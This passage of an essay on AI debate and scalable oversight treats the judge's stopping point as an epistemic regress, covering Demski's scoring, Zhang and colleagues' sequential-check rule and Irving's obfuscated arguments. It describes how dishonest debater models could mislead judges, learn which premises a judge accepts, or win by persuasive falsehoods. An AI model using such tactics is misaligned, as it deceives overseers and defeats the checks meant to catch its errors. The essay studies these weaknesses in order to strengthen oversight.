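Michael Rescorla's *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) makes a related distinction between the epistemic regress, which concerns what makes a belief justified, and the dialectical regress, which concerns what speakers owe to people who challenge their assertions. Rescorla accepts that some beliefs are basic, but he holds that every assertion is open to challenge and that a speaker must defend a challenged assertion or withdraw it. A questioner could therefore prolong a discussion forever without showing that the speaker's beliefs lack justification.

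Inusah (2020) argues in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics* that infinitism works best as an answer to the dialectical regress. On that reading, the coder must always be ready to defend another claim, but the judge's beliefs needn't rest on an infinite series of reasons.

Debate can therefore end even though every statement in it is open to dispute. The reviewer may challenge anything the coder says, and the judge settles the last dispute with a belief that doesn't depend on either model's argument. The judge needs such a belief because an argument can win agreement without any connection to truth. Frank Zenker raised this objection, in a talk described in *OSSA Day 3*, to the proposal that arguers should choose reasons their community already accepts. The danger is greater when models are rewarded for winning the judge's agreement, because training then teaches them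 which premises the judge accepts.

### What entitles the judge to stop at the library version?

Debates end because the rules limit their depth and the debaters pursue only the disputed claim. Neither fact is a reason to believe the last claim made. In the dispute over the code change, the coder cited the library's documentation, and the reviewer replied that the production system ran a different version. If the debate had reached its turn limit just before that reply, the judge could have confirmed that the documentation supported the coder, and might then have approved the change based on documentation for the wrong version.

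The version number is a better place to stop than the documentation. The judge can look it up on the server without relying on either model's word, and the lookup will normally reveal if the server runs a different version. The documentation would have been the same whichever version the server ran, so checking it couldn't have exposed the problem.

Stopping is arbitrary if the only explanation for it is that time ran out. Stopping at the version number has a better explanation, although the judge could still be wrong. The judge might check a test server by accident, or someone might have changed the library without updating its version number.

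On the default-and-challenge view, the judge doesn't have to rule out such possibilities in advance, but must reconsider if the reviewer produces evidence for one of them, such as a log showing that someone altered the library last week. A strict turn limit would prevent the reviewer from presenting such evidence. But without any limit, a dishonest reviewer could delay every change by raising one doubt after another. A sensible rule might allow another turn only for a doubt that comes with something new for the judge to check.

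Even a perfect lookup settles only this dispute. Nothing in the debate can give the judge grounds for trusting the reviewer to find any more serious fault. Those grounds must come from the reviewer's record, such as how often it finds faults that people have planted.

### When the judge's own verdict is wrong

The series of reasons ends with the judge, so one objection is that debate assumes the judge is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct.

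This assumption is harmless when the question is about human judgement. In the review of caffeine research, the debaters disputed what share of people would call a study clearly flawed, which can be settled by asking people. Asking people can't settle which version is on a server, because a thousand of them could agree and all be wrong. When an end point is a fact that doesn't depend on human judgement, a theorem of this kind guarantees only that the verdict matches what people would say.

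Developers can reply that an imperfect judge is still useful if they can measure how often it errs. They can mix in end points whose answers they know, count the judge's mistakes, and allow for that error rate when they interpret its verdicts.

The reply works well for version numbers and arithmetic. But a judge, unlike a thermometer, faces an opponent who can choose what is tested, and a judge who is right about 99% of typical end points may do much worse on the ones a dishonest debater picks. Small steps can also be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

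For questions about fairness or taste, there may be no independent answer to measure the judge against. Developers then have to decide, without error rates to guide them, whose judgement counts and under what conditions, such as how much time and information the judges get.

### Assumptions that nobody challenges

Another objection is that two debaters never dispute an assumption they share. If the coder and the reviewer both believe that production runs the documented version, they won't debate which version it runs.

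The conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use shows how easily this can happen. A schedule has a conflict if a session falls outside the recorded availability of its speakers or room, or if two sessions that share a speaker or room overlap. Back-to-back sessions are allowed. If Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:30 in a building fifteen minutes away, every listed requirement holds and a random check will always pass, but Lee will miss the start of the panel.

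Random checks can find a false item that nobody suspects, but only if the item is on the list being checked. If a second model raises no objection, that adds little support for a claim, because models often make the same mistakes. An unchallenged claim deserves more confidence only if someone in the debate would probably have noticed a problem with it.

Williams would reply that no inquiry can question everything at once, because doubt also rests on assumptions. A reviewer who doubts the version number may rely on a server log, and would need some other evidence to question the log. On this view, shared assumptions are a normal condition of inquiry, and participants go wrong only if they refuse to reconsider one when evidence against it appears.

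This is a good answer for the conference, because Lee will complain and the organiser can then add travel time to the list. It is weaker when the first sign of an error is serious damage, or when developers have already used the verdict to train a model. In those cases it makes sense to look for missing assumptions beforehand, for example by comparing lists of requirements written separately by people with different experience.

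### Carroll's tortoise

A judge who accepts every subclaim must still accept that together they establish the main claim. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 how this can start another regress. In his dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the tortoise grants two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of a triangle are things that are equal to the same thing.

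Achilles concludes (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise refuses to accept Z and asks Achilles to write down another premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the list of premises never ends.

A reviewer could do the same with a coder's argument. The reviewer might accept all ten subclaims the coder gives to show that a change is safe, but dispute the inference from them to that conclusion. If the coder adds an eleventh subclaim, that the first ten make the change safe, the reviewer can accept that too and still dispute the inference from all eleven.

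The usual reply is that accepting a rule of inference means being willing to draw the conclusions it allows, and adding the rule to the premises can't replace that willingness. A program such as Lean, for example, applies its rules to each line of a proof without needing a further proof that it may apply them. A human judge also has to be able to make some inferences unaided, because no protocol can help someone who accepts every premise but never draws a conclusion.

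This reply is convincing for logic, but many debates use rules that a reasonable person could reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that are objectionable in themselves from those that only reveal some other flaw in a theory. Carroll's regress is useful to an overseer in the second way, because it draws attention to the rule the judge is applying.

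In Li and colleagues' social science example, everyone agreed in advance to settle a statistical assumption by going with the majority of published papers. Neither Alice nor Bob can win by arguing that this rule is poor, even if all the papers reused one faulty dataset. People have to judge the rule before the debate begins, and the debate does not check their judgement.

### Objections that have objections

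In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski argues for debate without assuming that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome is terrible by human standards, there is always some way to explain to a person why. Demski calls such an explanation a *defeater*. Since a clever but misleading objection could also persuade the judge, he adds a second assumption, that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. It follows that any bad argument, at any level of the debate, has a flaw that someone could explain.

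The judge evaluates each new statement as if nobody were going to refute it. A player who seems to have decisively defeated the previous statement gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes gets 0 for that turn.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first model suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This persuades the judge, so the second model gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat the doughnuts. The judge agrees, which brings both models to −1, and the second concedes.

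A player must lose more points for being defeated than they gain for persuading the judge, or a defeated player would do better by lying than by conceding. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the debate ending after each turn, and the opponent always exposes a lie if the debate continues. A player who persuades the judge with a lie gains 1 point immediately. If the player lost only 1 point for being defeated, lying would score 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0 for conceding. With a loss of 2 points, lying would score 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average.

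When both players are honest, the debate ends because neither has a good objection left. That would be a principled place to stop, but the judge sees only that a player has conceded, not whether a good objection remains. In the discussion below the article, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the debate as a tree of claims in which a concession stands for the claim that no defeater exists. That claim is true if the players play perfectly, but Demski asked how a person could verify that they had.

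If every argument has a persuasive false objection, a player who suspects the opponent of dishonesty may also concede at once to avoid losing more points. Demski estimates that trying to expose a lie is worthwhile only if success is more than twice as likely as a dishonest comeback. After the exchange with Shah, Demski accepted that if dishonest players can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Demski also admitted that the article gave little reason to prefer this scoring to zero-sum rewards.

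The article is still useful for explaining what the judge takes for granted. In the argument that debate can reach PSPACE, the judge accepts a debater's claim about a huge computation until the other debater refutes it. Demski notes that this amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. In Demski's version, the judge weighs each statement on its merits, without relying on the debaters' ability to back it up. This version reaches only NP, because later turns protect the judge from being misled but add no computational power. Much of debate's theoretical strength therefore comes from accepting unchallenged claims.

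### Correction without a final authority

Another of Demski's proposals, the research agenda *Learning Normativity* (2020), gives up the idea of a final judgement and draws an analogy with language. No authority settles what correct English is. Speakers correct one another's sentences, but they also disagree with dictionaries and argue about which corrections to follow.

Demski wants AI systems to learn from people in a similar way. A person could correct a system's answer, the way it interprets such corrections, or the way it learned to interpret them. People could give feedback at every level, and any of that feedback could itself be corrected. Because there is no highest level, the system would have to apply what it learns at one level to the others instead of learning each from scratch.

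A company could apply this idea to its code reviews by treating each verdict as a place to stop checking for now. After a failure, it might reverse the verdict on one code change, then revise the guideline that treats documentation as proof of how a library behaves. If several guidelines failed in the same way, it might change how it writes guidelines.

This could look circular, since people would use their judgement to correct their judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a version of this in a 2008 essay, "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom". He asks why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past, when the obvious answer is that this expectation has worked before. He accepts that people can examine their reasoning only with the reasoning they have. This still differs from assuming what one wants to prove, because the examination can reveal faults and lead people to change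 how they think.

The essay also shows that this defence has limits, because self-examination can't repair every possible judge. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who believe that whatever has happened often is less likely to happen again. When asked why they keep a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. Their reasoning is consistent by their own standards, and no argument that relies on past success would persuade them. A judge therefore has to begin with standards that are at least roughly right.

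Planting errors to see whether a judge catches them can provide some evidence that the judge is reliable, because the judge could fail the test. People still use their own judgement when they read the results. A judge learns much less from rereading their own verdicts and finding them convincing.

Openness to correction also doesn't determine when to act. The company has to approve or reject the change today, and it can correct a mistake only after someone discovers it. If the verdict was used as a training reward, the model will have learned from it by then. Demski's agenda lists what a learning system should be able to do but doesn't provide a tested way to build one.

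### Accepting a claim after enough passed checks

The September 2026 proposal by Zhang and colleagues gives a rule for when to act. Before the review, the user chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*b*, where

*b* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Here *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the user carries out correctly, and *c* is the lowest chance that the user carries out a check correctly. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes whenever the user makes a mistake. The user accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out before then.

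One example is checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying large matrices by hand is laborious, so Freivalds' check instead multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random column of numbers and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so *q* is 0.5, and the example's assumptions imply that *c* is about 0.991. The example assumes that an honest model responds adequately at least 99% of the time in each round. With δ = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20.

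| Passed checks | Evidence | Highest chance that a false claim gets this far | Lowest chance that a true claim does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 25.4% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 12.8% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 15.5 | 6.5% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 30.7 | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The user accepts the product after the fifth check. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on false acceptance holds no matter how the model adapts its answers, provided *q* and *c* are valid for every round. They also wanted to reject true claims at most 10% of the time, and five checks meet this target.

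Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort would leave up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, because the longer calculation is harder to do without a mistake. But this comparison depends on how demanding each task is assumed to be. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets in a single check.

Extra checks can eventually do more harm than good. In another example, the chance of accepting a false claim must be at most 10%, the chance of rejecting a true one must be at most 20%, and the user becomes slightly less reliable each round. Any fixed length from two to 11 rounds meets both targets. One round is too few to rule out a false claim, and 12 rounds give a tired user too many chances to reject a true one.

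Random checks work much less well for the conference schedule. Suppose it has 20 requirements, exactly one of which fails. A random check misses the conflict 95% of the time, so even an organiser who never makes a mistake needs 59 passed checks before the evidence reaches 20. Checking all 20 requirements once would take about a third of the work. If the organiser is only 98% reliable, they need 60 checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule drops to about 30%.

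The organiser may prefer to follow up suspicious entries instead of checking at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round has a fixed chance of using a random check. Follow-up questions might catch nothing, so they add no guaranteed evidence. If half the checks are random, a perfectly reliable organiser needs 119 passes instead of 59.

The rule gives a good reason to stop at a particular check, since by then the chance of false acceptance is below a limit the user chose in advance. It doesn't establish *q* and *c*, which Zhang and colleagues take as given. A mathematical proof supplies *q* for the matrix check. Evidence for *c* has to come from studying people, including how they perform when a model is trying to confuse them. The regress of checkers then ends in a claim about how reliable a person is at one kind of task. Researchers can test that claim once and use the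 result in many reviews.

They have not yet tested it for this protocol. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions with a second model in the user's place. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. In two tests where the first model had to defend a wrong answer, the second rejected most of the defences. No people took part, so the simulations provide no estimate of *c*. The theory also covers only claims with a definite truth value, which leaves out many questions about whether a plan is wise or fair.

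### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman systems

People can measure a judge's reliability on today's models, but superhuman systems may produce arguments unlike any in the tests. Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving discussed scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* that they began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably could not achieve *superalignment*, the alignment of superhuman AI. Irving strongly disagreed.

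Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so showing that individual judges are reliable wouldn't be enough to refute it. Someone still has to choose the judges, write the rules they apply, notice mistakes and delay a release when the checks fail. A correct verdict on a library version doesn't help if the company approves the change anyway.

Despite this disagreement, Irving said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale. Models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Irving concludes that experiments do not yet test the conditions that will matter for superintelligence.

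Irving also described obfuscated arguments, where a model might be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, even when the evidence against it is decisive. A judge could then correctly assess everything they heard and still accept a false claim. Human judgement can therefore anchor the process only if the debaters present the evidence that matters.

Irving doesn't expect more tests on current models to settle whether they will. Resolution, the research organisation Irving co-founded, plans to write mathematical models of superhuman systems with limited abilities and look for protocols that provably work in them. It also plans small experiments that reproduce particular obstacles, so developers can learn which protocols fail before they depend on one.
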